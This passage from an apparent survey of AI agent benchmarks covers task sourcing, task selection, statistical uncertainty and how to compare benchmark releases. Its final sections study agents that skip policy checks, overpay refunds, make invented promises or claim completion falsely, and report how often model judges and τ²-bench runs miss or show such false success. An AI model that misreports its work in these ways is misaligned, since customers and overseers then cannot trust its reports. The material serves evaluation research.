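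LLM Reference's *Agents' Last Exam* lists a higher Google DeepMind result of 75.8% from November 2026, but that figure is an average that includes partial credit. Gemini 4 Carbon scores 77.4% on Snorkel AI's leaderboard by the same kind of measure.

### Changing the conditions of a task

Benchmark authors can also take a working task and change the conditions around it. *EvoArena* (Xu, Li and colleagues, 2026) did this with the 89 tasks of Terminal-Bench, where agents work by typing commands. In one task, the agent must publish a web page called `hello.html` on port 8080. Later versions keep that goal but change how the page is deployed, where it is stored, which permissions apply and which branch of the code the agent may use.

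Xu and colleagues build such a chain by listing the files, software dependencies, interfaces and tests that a task relies on, and planning a series of realistic changes to them. They apply the changes in order, so each version keeps the earlier changes. They then check that a reference solution passes each version's tests. Four of the 356 new versions failed this check, leaving 441 tasks including the originals. Nearly half of the new versions change a protocol or the format of the input or output.

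*EvoArena* has two other parts. The first has 50 chains of 5 to 15 updates each, taken from the real histories of 12 software projects. After every step, Xu and colleagues apply the project's own update, regardless of what the agent wrote, so that one failure doesn't affect later steps. The second has 505 multiple-choice questions about a user whose preferences change over many conversations, which is closer to a memory test than to agent work.

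*Step accuracy* is the share of individual tasks, updates or questions that an agent gets right. *Chain accuracy* measures success over a whole chain, but its definition differs between the parts. The results below are averages over eight models.

| Part of EvoArena | Step accuracy | Chain accuracy | How chain accuracy works |
|---|---|---|---|
| Terminal tasks | 43.6% | 21.5% | The share of chains in which the agent solves every version |
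| Software projects | 27.9% | 10.0% | The share of a chain completed before the first failure |
| User preferences | 47.3% | 40.0% | The share of chains in which the agent answers every question correctly |

Xu and colleagues conclude from the lower chain scores that agents have trouble keeping up with change. The scores are not very clear evidence of this, because getting several things right in a row is always harder than getting one right. GPT-5.5 solved 62.8% of the terminal tasks. If its successes had been spread at random, it would have completed only about 10% of five-version chains, but it completed 31.8%, so its successes were concentrated in certain chains. On the software projects, it solved 49.7% of the steps, and random successes would have given a chain accuracy of about 11.5%, close to the actual 12.2%. The gap between question and chain accuracy is small for the preference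 questions because the 505 questions are divided into 313 chains, so many chains contain only one question.

In the terminal tasks, the standard agent has no memory between runs, so each version is a separate task to it, and chain accuracy measures how consistently it solves variants of the same job. Gemini 3.1 Pro solved fewer individual terminal tasks than GPT-5.5 (53.8%) but completed more whole chains (39.3%), so a company that needs an agent to keep working through software updates might prefer it.

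Xu and colleagues also gave agents a record of what had changed between versions and why. On the terminal tasks, average step accuracy rose from 43.6% to 46.0% and chain accuracy from 21.5% to 27.6%. This suggests that some failures came from not knowing about earlier versions. The gains were much smaller on the software projects, at 0.4 points for step accuracy and 2.1 points for chain accuracy.

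EvoClaw, another 2026 benchmark, also follows the histories of software projects. It has 98 tasks from seven projects, and Li and colleagues describe it as a static release. It can test whether agents cope with changing software, but its tasks are fixed, so it will go out of date unless its authors collect newer histories. The same applies to *EvoArena*'s current chains.

### Tasks written by agents

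TRACE, a 2025 method by Guo and colleagues, uses agents to rewrite existing tasks to make them harder, which a simple change such as a new file path may not do. One agent studies a task and its solution to see where a solver might struggle, then proposes ways to extend the task. A second agent carries out a proposal by exploring the web or running code, and records every step. It then writes a new question whose answer is the final result of those steps. A third agent checks the reasoning and repeats the recorded steps to confirm that they give the same result.

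Guo and colleagues illustrate this with a question asking for the title of Taylor Swift's debut album. The agent looks up one of the album's music videos, finds the actor who stars in it, and learns that he also made music and appeared in a television series that premiered in 2003. The new question uses these facts to describe the actor without naming him, and asks for the title of his debut album. To answer it, someone has to work out which video, actor and series it refers to.

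Working backward from the answer lets an agent write a question that it might not have been able to solve. In tests on GAIA, models' scores fell as rewriting rounds increased. Repeating the steps also catches broken links and invented facts. It does not prove that the answer is unique, since another actor might fit the same description, so the method still depends on an agent's judgment that the question is unambiguous. The bigger weakness is that the method does not steer tasks toward work that people want done. Hardly anyone needs to identify a musician by way of a music video.

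Other methods generate the whole task. *SkillHorizon* (Liu, Su et al., 2026) uses rules to combine small business procedures into longer jobs, in which later steps need the results of earlier ones. A reference run of one of its 1,050 tasks takes from about 64,000 to a million tokens (the word fragments that models read and write). Because the rules determine the length, Liu and colleagues could compare agents on similar work of different lengths. On longer jobs, agents more often submitted a failed answer with a lot of work unfinished, even though they had tool calls left. The effect of length would be harder to isolate in a collection of real requests, where long jobs differ from short ones in many other ways.

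*ClawEnvKit* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) goes furthest in automation. A user types a request, such as ten email tasks of medium difficulty, and a language model writes the instructions, tools, prepared data and scoring rules. The system produced 1,040 tasks for $80 in model fees, or less than eight cents each. It rejects tasks with contradictory rules or missing pieces and tries again up to three times. But it checks whether a task is solvable only by asking a language model a single question. *EvoArena* requires a working solution, and TRACE requires a repeatable route to the answer. *ClawEnvKit* requires neither, so an impossible task can easily be mistaken for a hard one.

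### Choosing between the sources

| Source | Realism | Privacy | Cost of new tasks | Leakage | Control of difficulty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Download counts | Real topics, invented details | No personal data needed | Low | Low until release | Only by discarding tasks |
| Logged requests | High for the people in the logs | Needs consent and careful review | High, with few survivors | Low until release | Only by discarding tasks |
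| Experts' projects | High, but limited to checkable results | Contributors must be free to share the work | Probably the highest | Low for the private tasks | Moderate, through review |
| Changed conditions | As good as the original task and the changes | Little risk if the original is public | Moderate | The original solution may be known | Good for the type of change, less so for difficulty |
| Tasks written by agents | Often low | Little risk | Very low | Low if made on demand | Strong |

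The table shows a conflict between realism and control of difficulty. Many of the tasks people request are too easy to separate the best models, as Claw-Eval-Live's workspace tasks already show. Filtering out the easy requests makes the ranking more informative, but the score then no longer estimates how much of people's work an agent can do. A company that wants such an estimate should probably take tasks from logs, ideally its own, and accept that some will be easy.

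The differences in cost are smaller than they look, because cheap tasks still need checking. An audit like OpenAI's of SWE-bench Pro would cost far more than eight cents per task. With expert review, much of the checking happens at the start, which prevents faulty tasks from affecting published scores. A few faulty tasks may not matter much, though, for practice or a quick internal comparison.

ClawEnvKit describes its tasks as free of contamination by construction. That is fair for a task generated after a model's training ended, but it stops being true of a published set once new models train on it. Private tasks stay fresh for longer. A chain of changed versions of old tasks could help detect leaks as well as avoid them, because a memorized solution can make an agent fail on a changed version. If a model solves the original task and then uses the old file path in a version that clearly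 states a new one, it may be repeating something it saw in training, though carelessness could cause the same mistake.

A benchmark can combine several sources of tasks. Lv and colleagues define a second score for RealClawBench that weights each category of task by its share of real sessions. The same weighting would work for tasks written by experts or made by changing existing tasks, and maintainers could update the weights from newer logs every few months.

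## Selecting tasks for a release and comparing releases

Benchmark developers usually end up with more working tasks than they want to release. Li and colleagues had 157 candidates for Claw-Eval-Live and released 105. They framed the selection as an optimization problem so that others could check and repeat it.

### Choosing 105 tasks from 157

Li and colleagues first ran pilot models on the candidates and ranked the top five: Claude Opus, GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet, GLM-5 and Kimi K2.5. Five models make ten pairs. A task earns a point for each pair in which the higher-ranked model scored at least as well on it as the lower-ranked one, so every task has between 0 and 10 points. The problem is then to

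maximize *a*₁*x*₁ + *a*₂*x*₂ + … + *a*₁₅₇*x*₁₅₇

Here *a*ₜ is the number of points for task *t*, and *x*ₜ is 1 if the task goes into the release and 0 if it doesn't. The *x* values must add up to 105, and each of 22 task families, such as HR or finance, must have at least one task in the release. *x*ₜ must also be 0 for any task that all pilot models passed or all failed, since such a task can't show which model is better.

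Li and colleagues use a standard solver, but sorting would give an equally good answer. One could take the highest-scoring eligible task from each family, then fill the other 83 places with the highest-scoring eligible tasks that remain.

Their paper lists these five models' scores on 20 of the released tasks, so anyone can work out the points by hand. These are leaderboard scores, not the pilot scores used to select the tasks, so the calculated points only illustrate the rule.

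| Task | Opus | GPT-5.4 | Sonnet | GLM-5 | Kimi | Points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Audit of helpdesk response times | 0.81 | 0.70 | 0.60 | 0.82 | 0.47 | 7 |
| Meeting preparation | 0.05 | 0.76 | 0.91 | 0.05 | 0.91 | 4 |
| HR onboarding | 0.56 | 0.53 | 0.55 | 0.42 | 0.53 | 8 |
| Disk usage | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 10 |

On the helpdesk audit, GLM-5 beat all three models ranked above it. Three of the ten model pairs therefore contradict the ranking, and the task scores seven points. All five models did equally well on the disk-usage task, but it still gets full marks because ties count as agreement.

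Li and colleagues list meeting preparation among the tasks that best separate the models, but it earns only four points because the models that did well on it were not the ones that ranked high in the pilot. The objective therefore rewards agreement with the pilot ranking, not the ability to tell models apart. Only the rule against tasks on which all models get the same result favors tasks that separate them.

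### Building the ranking into the result

This makes the selection partly circular. Suppose two models are equally good across all 157 candidates, but one scores slightly higher in the pilot by luck. The rule then favors tasks on which that model did well, so its lead is likely to reappear in the release. The five pilot models finish in the same order on the final leaderboard as in the pilot, which is therefore weak evidence that the order is right.

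The effect is probably modest. The selection removed only 52 of the 157 candidates, and each pair of models contributes only one point in ten. The released tasks also still include many results that go against the pilot ranking. Across the 20 tasks, the model with the higher pilot rank scored higher in 104 comparisons, lower in 58, and the same in 38. This bias could easily decide the order of two close models, but it is unlikely to explain a gap of ten or fifteen points.

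Other benchmarks give some idea of how well Claw-Eval-Live's ranking holds elsewhere. Five of its models also appear on the leaderboard for RealClawBench, which Lv and colleagues built from logged requests.

| Model | Claw-Eval-Live | RealClawBench |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 66.7% | 52.1% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 61.9% | 55.3% |
| MiniMax M2.7 | 54.3% | 53.7% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 53.3% | 57.4% |
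| Qwen 3.6 Plus | 50.5% | 55.8% |

The best of the five on one benchmark is the worst on the other. The two benchmarks cover different work and use different harnesses, so this doesn't show that the selection rule distorted anything. But the leader on Claw-Eval-Live may not be the best agent for a company's own jobs.

Some selection methods avoid the circularity. *ClawProBench* (Xiao, 2026) tried candidate tasks on six models and favored those on which the models disagreed, regardless of which models won. *Are Near-Tied LLM Rankings Robust to Family-DIF-Guided Benchmark Recomposition?* (2026) divides models into two halves, keeping each developer's models together. It uses one half's answers to choose the questions for scoring the other half, so no developer's models influence the choice of their own test.

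*Efficient SWE Agent Benchmarking via Trajectory-Aware Evaluation* (2026) notes that choosing the tasks that best separate models tends to select ones that are too hard and too similar to one another. It proposes dividing tasks into difficulty levels and taking the most informative ones from each.

Another weakness of Claw-Eval-Live's optimization is that it omits the demand weights. The weights influence how many candidates each kind of work has, but the optimization then guarantees each kind only one task per family. The remaining 83 places go to the tasks with the most points, regardless of demand. Li and colleagues could fix this by requiring the number of tasks of each kind to stay within, say, two of its share of demand. That constraint is also linear, so the same solver could handle it.

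### Tasks that every model passes or fails

The rule excludes tasks that all the pilot models passed or all of them failed. Even so, all 13 leaderboard models pass 19 of the released tasks, and all 13 fail another 27, so only the remaining 59 affect the ranking by pass rate.

Li and colleagues explain that the pilot used a more lenient pass rule than the leaderboard, which requires a score of at least 0.80. That could account for the 27 failures. For example, Opus scored 0.56 on the HR onboarding task and GLM-5 scored 0.42, so both fail it on the leaderboard. If the pilot's pass mark had been 0.50, Opus would have passed and GLM-5 would have failed, so the task would have been kept.

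A more lenient pass mark can't explain the 19 passes, because a model that scores 0.80 also clears any lower mark. All five ranked pilot models are on the leaderboard, so these tasks should have been unanimous in the pilot too. Li and colleagues don't explain the discrepancy, but the pilot may have included a weaker model that failed these tasks, some model may have failed by chance, or the team may have changed the tasks or graders afterward.

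The 27 tasks that no model passed also affect how to interpret Opus's top score of 66.7%, from which Li and colleagues conclude that "the ceiling is still far away". Those tasks account for 27 of Opus's 35 failures, and Opus passed 70 of the other 78.

Some of these tasks are surely just hard. Others may have a check that no reasonable answer would satisfy, like many of the tasks OpenAI found broken in SWE-bench Verified. The HR family, with an average pass rate of 6.8%, and the management family, with no passes, would be good places to start an audit.

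### How much the leaderboard can show

If the tasks are independent draws from a larger pool, Opus's pass rate of 66.7% on 105 tasks has a standard error of √(0.667 × 0.333 / 105), or about 4.6 percentage points, and a 95% interval of about 58% to 76%. Tasks in the same family resemble one another, so the true uncertainty is probably larger.

GPT-5.4 is in second place with 67 passes, three fewer than Opus, which is a gap of 2.9 points. If the two models had taken separate tests, the standard error of that gap would be about 6.6 points. But they took the same test, and a hard task lowers both scores. A paired comparison uses this by looking only at the tasks on which the models disagree:

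standard error = √(*b* + *c* − (*b* − *c*)²/*n*) / *n*

Here *b* is the number of tasks that only Opus passed, *c* is the number that only GPT-5.4 passed, and *n* is 105. The paper doesn't give *b* and *c*, but Opus failed 35 tasks and no model passed 27 of those, so *c* is at most 8. Since *b* is three higher than *c*, it is at most 11, and the standard error is at most 4.1 points.

That is a clear improvement on 6.6, but still not enough to separate the two models. If each of those 19 disagreements were a coin flip, one model would lead by at least three tasks about 65% of the time. The 20 published tasks include two that only GPT-5.4 passed, so there must be at least seven disagreements. Even with only seven, a lead that large would occur 45% of the time.

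By the same reasoning, Opus's 13-task lead over MiniMax M2.7, in fifth place, would occur by chance at most about 2% of the time. So Opus is probably better at these tasks than the models from fifth place down, but the top four are too close to rank.

*Benchmark Factory* (2026) describes the same difficulty on a smaller coding benchmark. Only three of its 52 tasks separated one pair of models and only seven separated another, which is too few to establish a five-point difference.

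Results also vary from run to run, but the published matrix has only one score per model and task. When Ye and colleagues ran Claw-Eval three times, Opus 4.6 passed 80.8% of the general tasks at least once but only 70.8% every time, so its result varied on one task in ten. Xiao found far more variation. Across 37 entries, agents solved an average of 66.4% of tasks at least once in three tries but only 28.9% every time. Many of these changes cancel out over a whole benchmark. Ye and colleagues report a typical standard deviation of 1.2 points between runs, much less than the uncertainty from the choice of tasks.

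The leaderboard is also out of date. Its models are from spring 2026, and no scores for newer ones seem to have appeared. Newer models would probably do better, judging by related benchmarks. Claude Opus 4.7 scores 13.7 points higher than Opus 4.6 on RealClawBench, and Opus 4.8 reaches 75.2% on Claw-Eval's general tasks. A newer model that beat Opus 4.6's total on Claw-Eval-Live by more than eight tasks would have to pass some that no earlier model had passed.

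### Running old models on new tasks

Because Li and colleagues discard tasks that all pilot models pass, each release will tend to get harder as models improve, and the top score could stay near two-thirds for years. A top score of 65% on a future version 1.1 therefore wouldn't mean that progress had stopped. Li and colleagues describe no method for putting the scores from two releases on one scale.

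The simplest method is to run some old models on the new tasks. If Opus 4.6 fell from 66.7% to 50% on version 1.1, a new model that scored 65% on that version would be 15 points better, even though its score is slightly lower than Opus's old one. *"LLM Agent Performance" Is Not a Single Evaluation Target* (2026) recommends this when maintainers want continuity between versions. Otherwise, it advises treating the versions as separate comparisons.

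Language models are easier to retest than people. According to *Adaptive Testing for LLM Evaluation* (2025), they don't get tired or improve with practice, so the same models can take every version of a benchmark. The main obstacle is that old models become unavailable. This problem is worse for finished agent products, which companies update constantly. In *xbench*, Chen, Ren and colleagues (2025) tested such products through their websites, where an old version may no longer be available.

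A handful of old models is enough to show that one release is harder than another, but not to convert scores between them precisely. *Frontier AI Forecasting Has a Measurement Problem* (2026) compared six systems' scores on two related multiple-choice tests, MMLU and MMLU-Pro. The slope of the line relating the two sets of scores was 1.31 in raw percentages and 0.98 after a standard transformation. The paper estimates that detecting a 10% departure from a proposed conversion would take roughly 23 to 31 systems tested on both.

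A more modest approach avoids conversion. *LiveHouse-TS* (2026), a live benchmark for time-series forecasting models, compares each pair of models only on releases that both completed. A new model stays "Provisional" until it has completed enough of the same releases as the others. This gives a fair ranking, but it doesn't show how much models have improved over time.

*MMBench-Live* (2026), a benchmark for models that handle images and text, finds that models that did well on the original version largely do well on the updated one too. Such a correlation can't show that the versions are equally hard, because it would be the same if every score had fallen by ten points.

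### Anchor tasks and item response models

Maintainers can also keep some tasks unchanged between releases. If new models do better than old ones on these *anchor tasks*, the models have improved. If old and new models do equally well on the anchors but differ on the rest, the other tasks have changed in difficulty. *Improving LLM Leaderboards with Psychometrical Methodology* (2025) suggests using an existing benchmark as an anchor, since part of it appears in two versions of a public leaderboard.

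An *item response model* turns this idea into a calculation. School testing has long used such models to compare students who took different exams. Chen and colleagues use this form:

*P*(success) = 1 / (1 + e^(−*a*(*θ* − *b*)))

*θ* is the agent's ability, *b* is the task's difficulty, and *a* controls how sharply the chance of success rises with ability. (A larger *a* gives a steeper curve, not a gentler one as Chen and colleagues say.) An agent whose ability equals the difficulty succeeds half the time. If *a* is 1 and its ability is one unit above the difficulty, it succeeds 73% of the time. A computer estimates all the abilities and difficulties together from the table of results, even if some results are missing.

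The two releases must still have a model or task in common. The formula depends only on *θ* − *b*, so adding 5 to every ability and every difficulty in the second release would leave all its predictions unchanged. Without that overlap, the data can't show whether the second group of agents is better or its tasks are easier. *Messier* (2026), which fits a formula of this kind to many agent benchmarks, therefore warns that its estimates are comparable only for models with enough benchmarks in common. It also drops every task that has the same result in all runs, since the difficulty of such a task can't be measured. This rule would remove 46 of the 105 tasks in Claw-Eval-Live's current table.

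Anchors are useful only while their difficulty stays the same. If their solutions leak into training data, the calculation will overstate progress on the whole benchmark. Maintainers should keep anchors private if they can, and check for any that suddenly become much easier than similar tasks.

Chen and colleagues tried their model on OpenCompass, a leaderboard that changes its questions every one to three months. Raw scores from different times were not comparable, whereas the estimated abilities showed steady growth and large jumps for DeepSeek and Gemini models. This pattern looks plausible, but they give no error figures and have no independent measure of ability to compare it with.

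ForecastBench, which tests predictions of future events, constantly has to deal with new questions. Forecasting Research Institute's *How well can large language models predict the future?* explains that its scores now adjust for the difficulty of each question, so a bad forecast on a hard question is penalized less. Good Judgment's *What ForecastBench Doesn’t Measure (Yet)* objects that the comparison with human experts is an extrapolation, because the experts answered their questions in mid-2024 and AI systems are now answering different ones. Good Judgment has a commercial interest in human forecasters, but the objection is fair because the adjustment depends on how well difficulty is estimated.

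### METR's change of task set

METR provides the best test of how these methods work for agents. Its time-horizon formula is an item response model in which a task's difficulty is the logarithm of the time it takes a skilled person. Because difficulty is based on human times instead of other models' results, METR can in principle add tasks without changing the scale.

For *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026), METR added 73 tasks, removed 15 and revised 53, which brought the total from 170 to 228 and left 102 unchanged. It also reran 14 of its 33 models. Most of the others were no longer available, needed a different harness, or had been too far behind the best models to affect the trend.

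| Model | Horizon, version 1.0 | Horizon, version 1.1 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (1106 version) | 8.5 minutes | 3.6 minutes | −57% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 56 minutes | 60 minutes | +7% |
| o3 | 94 minutes | 121 minutes | +29% |
| GPT-5 | 138 minutes | 214 minutes | +55% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 289 minutes | 320 minutes | +11% |

The models kept their order, but the estimated doubling time for horizons since 2023 fell from 165 days in the old version to 131 days in the new one. The larger number of long tasks also made the estimates for strong models more precise. The upper end of the interval for Opus 4.5 fell from 4.4 to 2.3 times the estimate, though the interval is still very wide.

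METR notes that the new figures mostly fall within the old confidence intervals, but also that those intervals allow for a completely new set of tasks, while most of the tasks were the same. The overlap is therefore less reassuring than it sounds. METR thinks the added tasks probably have a slightly different mix of difficulty, because it had no strict rule for choosing them. This wouldn't matter if human time measured difficulty perfectly. METR (2026) later considered letting difficulty for models differ from human time, but thought this was fairly unlikely to move the estimates outside their intervals.

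METR changed its harness at the same time, and sensibly tested the effect of that change separately. It ran five models on the old tasks in both harnesses and compared each model's scores task by task. Two models, GPT-4o and o3, did significantly better in the old harness. On the new tasks, each of the three models tested had nearly the same horizon in both harnesses. METR could therefore attribute most of the revision to the change in tasks and to random variation between runs. Estimates based only on the 102 unchanged tasks would have helped separate those two causes.

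METR's revision suggests that a benchmark can change its tasks and still rank models reliably, at least when the models are as far apart as these. Growth rates are more sensitive to such changes, and comparing GPT-4's old figure with GPT-5's new one would mix two scales that differ by up to half. METR avoids this by labeling the versions and keeping both on its website.

A version label should cover the harness and the grader as well as the tasks. Xiao ran four models in four successive releases of the OpenClaw harness on the same 68 tasks. One model's score varied by 0.052 across releases on a scale from 0 to 1, more than the largest gap between models within any release (0.041). *Benchmark Factory* found that a grading model from another company ranked the agents in the same order but gave scores about 11.5 points higher.

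Even a new version of the same grading model can shift the scores. In *LLM Judges as Raters* (2026), a study of essay grading, one such upgrade moved scores by up to 13% of the scale. Maintainers can again use anchors to address this, in this case a set of old answers that they regrade whenever the grading model changes.

Labels also show readers how old a score is. *LLM Evaluation is a Forecasting Problem* (2026) used the monthly results of 28 models on LiveCodeBench to predict their results in later months, and the predictions became less accurate further into the future. When the models were grouped into 20 families, the average error was 0.082 one month ahead and 0.187 twelve months ahead. A year-old score can still be useful, but it is a much worse guide than a recent one to how a model will do on new problems.

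### Held-out tasks

Benchmark developers can leave some tasks out of the regular updates. If they keep these *held-out tasks* secret, they can also use them to detect leaks. When a model does much better on public tasks than on held-out tasks of the same kind and difficulty, it is likely that the model has seen the public tasks or that its developer has tuned the agent to them.

ClawProBench has a main set of 102 tasks that can change and a frozen held-out set of 68. The held-out tasks are meant to give Xiao a fixed test for measuring reliability and comparing harnesses. Because they are public, they can't reveal leaks the way private tasks can.

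Among 29 models tested on both sets, the rank correlation was only 0.18, where 1 would mean the same order and 0 no relation. The 95% interval runs from −0.23 to 0.54, so the data are compatible with no relation or a moderate one, but not with close agreement. Xiao sensibly draws no firm conclusion from this. The main set includes 36 tasks that test features specific to OpenClaw, while every held-out task uses local files and requires an answer in a fixed format. Xiao also chose the held-out tasks because models disagreed on them, which makes them a poor sample of ordinary requests. A held-out set would need the same mix of work as the main set to confirm a leaderboard or connect two releases.

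For future updates, Xiao recommends delaying the release of some tasks or rotating them, and publishing their hashes in advance. A hash is a short code computed from a file, and any change to the file changes the code. Once the tasks became public, outsiders could use the hashes to confirm that nobody had altered them after seeing the results.

Private tasks are harder to audit, and they become less secret each time someone tests a model through its developer's servers, because the developer receives a copy of every prompt. Maintainers who also use these tasks as an anchor for comparing releases therefore need to replace a few at a time, while the others are still reliable.

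## What the final response conceals

An agent can refund a customer the correct amount without first checking that the order is eligible. Its reply will be the same as if it had checked, so nobody can spot the omission by reading it. *trajectory-judge* (Mohammadi, 2026) uses cases like this to measure what *model judges* miss. A model judge is a language model that scores an agent's run against written criteria.

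Suppose an agent handles the same request twice, once correctly and once with a mistake along the way, and sends the same reply both times. A judge that reads only the request and the reply receives identical input for both runs, so it can't tell them apart, and any difference between its verdicts is due to chance. A more capable model or a human grader would not help, nor would an answer key, because the key is the same for both runs. The grader needs other evidence, such as the steps the agent took or the records it left behind.

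The logic is simple enough that Mohammadi treats it as a control with a known result. The test shows how good such a judge can still look.

### Comparing each faulty run with a correct one

Researchers often report a judge's *recall*, the share of faulty runs that it flags. But a judge that flags every run has a recall of 100% and is useless. Mohammadi therefore matches each faulty run with the correct run it came from:

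paired discrimination = share of faulty runs flagged − share of their matching correct runs flagged

A judge scores 1 if it flags every faulty run and no correct ones, and 0 if it flags faulty runs no more often than correct ones.

To get matching runs, Mohammadi simulated a refund desk with seven tools and a written procedure. The agent must verify the customer, look up the order, read the refund policy and confirm eligibility. It must then refund exactly the authorized amount or escalate the case, and tell the customer only what it has established. The simulated payment tool pays a refund even if the agent never checked eligibility, because real payment systems generally don't enforce a company's procedures either.

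A script that always follows the procedure produced the correct runs, and the judges received 100 of them. A second program made 300 faulty runs, 50 for each of six types of fault, by changing one step of a correct run and replaying it. Two judges used the same 14-billion-parameter version of Qwen 2.5. The reply-only judge received the request and the reply. The step-checking judge also received every tool call and result, and was instructed to check each step against the procedure.

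| Fault | Reply changes | End state wrong | Reply-only judge: recall (discrimination) | Step-checking judge: recall (discrimination) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Looks up the order again instead of reading the policy | No | No | 34% (0.00) | 100% (1.00) |
| Looks up the policy for an invented product | No | No | 34% (0.00) | 100% (1.00) |
| Refunds the full price without checking eligibility | No | In 25 of 50 | 74% (0.00) | 100% (1.00) |
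| Refunds more than the authorized amount | No | Yes | 76% (0.00) | 100% (1.00) |
| Stops before refunding or escalating | Yes | Yes | 100% (0.66) | 96% (0.96) |
| Adds an invented promise to the reply | Yes | No | 50% (0.16) | 18% (0.18) |

On the four types of fault that leave the reply unchanged, the reply-only judge's recall ranged from 34% to 76%. But it flagged the matching correct runs just as often, so its discrimination was zero on all four. The step-checking judge flagged all 200 of these faults and none of the 100 correct runs.

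The reply-only judge was more likely to flag some kinds of request than others. It flagged 13 of 17 correct full-price refunds, but none of the 50 correct runs in which the agent escalated because the return was too late, the item was non-refundable or the order belonged to someone else. Two of the fault types can occur only when a refund is due, so their recall was higher. Mohammadi later reran the same prompt on a newer version of the software that runs the model. Recall on the four fault types fell to between 20% and 26%, and discrimination stayed at zero.

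A smaller model, Llama 3.1 8B, shows even more clearly why recall can mislead. When Mohammadi asked it to check each step, it flagged 397 of the 400 runs. Its 99% recall was the highest of any judge in the study, but its discrimination was about zero.

False alarms matter even more in practice, where most runs are correct. If 5% of runs were faulty, only about 9% of the reply-only judge's flags would be right. The step-checking judge raised no false alarms on 100 correct runs, but that is too few to rule out a false-alarm rate as high as 3.6%. At that rate, with 5% of runs faulty, 55% of its flags would be right.

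### Faults that appear only in the steps

The six types of fault can be sorted by what a grader would need to see.

| | End state correct | End state wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Reply unchanged | 125 faults | 75 faults |
| Reply changed | 50 faults | 50 faults |

The reply changes in 100 of the 300 faults, so a grader that reads only the reply can catch at most those 100. A grader that compares the end state with the correct one can catch 125. Because 50 faults show in both places, the two graders together can catch 175. The other 125 appear only in the steps. That share depends on Mohammadi's decision to include 50 faults of each type, so it does not estimate how often real agents make hidden mistakes.

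Mohammadi calls a fault *loud* if it makes the end state wrong and *silent* if it doesn't. A judge that saw only the reply flagged 84% of loud faults and 45% of silent ones, but its paired discrimination was only 0.39 on loud faults and 0.05 on silent ones. All of its discrimination on loud faults came from runs that stopped early, where the customer received a message saying that the agent was still looking into the request. When the agent refunded the wrong amount and sent the usual reply, the judge had no way to detect the error.

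The test exaggerates this problem because, in the 75 loud faults with an unchanged reply, the reply states the authorized amount although the agent refunded more. When Mohammadi let a real agent handle requests, it stated the amount it had actually refunded in all 20 of its refund replies. A real overpayment would therefore often show up in the reply. A grader with an answer key could then catch it, but a judge without one still could not determine which amount was correct.

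### The limits of checking the steps

The two judges differed in both their instructions and what they saw, so Mohammadi also tested the other two combinations. A judge told to check each step but shown only the reply still couldn't detect faults that left the reply unchanged. On faults that changed the reply, its discrimination was 0.49, about the same as the 0.53 of a judge with the same instructions that saw every step. A judge shown every step but told to assess only the reply reached a discrimination of 0.69 on faults that left the reply unchanged. It caught every refund that was unchecked or for the wrong amount, but only 6 of the 50 runs in which the agent looked up the order again instead of reading the policy. A judge therefore has to see the whole run to catch these faults, but it also needs to be told to examine it.

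The step-checking judge did badly on invented promises, which appear in the reply itself. One reply told the customer that the agent had cancelled a subscription linked to the order, though no tool result mentioned a subscription. The judge checked all six steps, found that they followed the procedure, and passed the run with 92% confidence. It missed 41 of the 50 invented promises. It caught all eight that used the same sentence about a voucher, but only one of the other 42. A majority vote of three step-checking judges tripled the cost and did not help, mostly because all three missed the same runs. A benchmark that grades the steps probably still needs a separate check that compares the reply with the evidence.

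The step-checking judge also looked less impressive on real runs. Mohammadi had the 14-billion-parameter model handle 60 requests and labeled the results with a rule-based checker. The checker found 13 failures, and in all of them the model stopped early.

| Runs by a real agent | Reply-only judge flagged | Step-checking judge flagged |
|---|---|---|
| 13 that the checker failed | 11 (85%) | 6 (46%) |
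| 47 that the checker passed | 18 (38%) | 4 (9%) |

The difference between the flag rates for failed and passing runs is 46 percentage points for the reply-only judge and 38 for the step-checking judge. With only 13 failures, these figures don't show that either judge is better at telling good runs from bad. The step-checking judge flagged far fewer passing runs, but it missed seven of the 13 failures. In those seven, the agent stopped after looking up the order and sent a reply that sounded like a resolution. The injected early stops were easier to catch because they all used the same message saying that the agent was still working on the case.

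Some of the 18 flags on runs that passed may be correct. The checker does not read replies, so it would have missed any invented promises in those runs. The same model was both agent and judge, which could have affected the result.

The main argument has stronger evidence than the results for any particular judge. If a fault leaves the final reply unchanged, no judge that receives only the reply can distinguish the faulty run from a clean one. The other results come from one simulated refund desk and two small models that are well behind current ones. A stronger model might detect the invented subscription. Real agents might also make hidden mistakes much less often than the injected faults suggest, and the 60 real runs can't settle this because the checker doesn't detect every type of fault.

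### Corrupt success and false success

*Beyond Task Completion* (Cao, Driouich and Thomas, 2026) introduced the term *corrupt success* for right results reached by breaking the rules. Its evaluation checks whether the agent's actions followed the policy, whether the agent described the policy correctly, whether its claims about its actions match its tool calls, and whether the data it reported match what the tools returned. On τ-bench, the customer-service benchmark, the paper classified between 27% and 78% of reported successes as corrupt.

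Advani (2026) points out in *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* that no run can be both a corrupt success, where the end state is correct, and a *false success*, where the agent reports completion but the end state is wrong. A run in which the agent fails and says so is neither.

All 175 silent faults at the refund desk are corrupt successes. The 75 loud faults with an unchanged reply are false successes, because the agent reports the correct refund after paying a different amount. The other 50 loud faults are early stops where the agent says it hasn't finished. State grading, which checks the database, would catch every false success here but no corrupt success.

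The distinction between a corrupt success and a false success is less clear to the customer. If an agent issues the right refund but falsely claims to have cancelled a subscription, the result is a corrupt success because the records are correct. But a customer who believes the claim will keep paying for the subscription, as they would after a false success.

*MCAIR* (2026) defines false success similarly, by comparing whether the agent completed the task with whether it reported doing so. That comparison also identifies the opposite error, in which the agent completes the task but does not say so. Final-response grading can therefore fail runs in which the agent completed the task, as well as pass runs in which it did not.

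### How often reports of success are wrong

Advani measured false success in 9,876 runs from the public leaderboard of τ²-bench, the successor to τ-bench. The runs came from eight model families and covered customer service for an airline, a shop and a telecom company. Of these runs, 1,730 failed the benchmark's check of the end state. Advani then searched the agent's last message in each failed run for claims of completion, such as "has been processed", and admissions of failure, such as "I cannot".

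| Domain | Failed runs | False success | Honest failure | Unclear |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Airline | 393 | 45% | 38% | 17% |
| Retail | 895 | 47% | 28% | 24% |
| Telecom | 442 | 3% | 79% | 18% |
| All | 1,730 | 36% | 44% | 21% |

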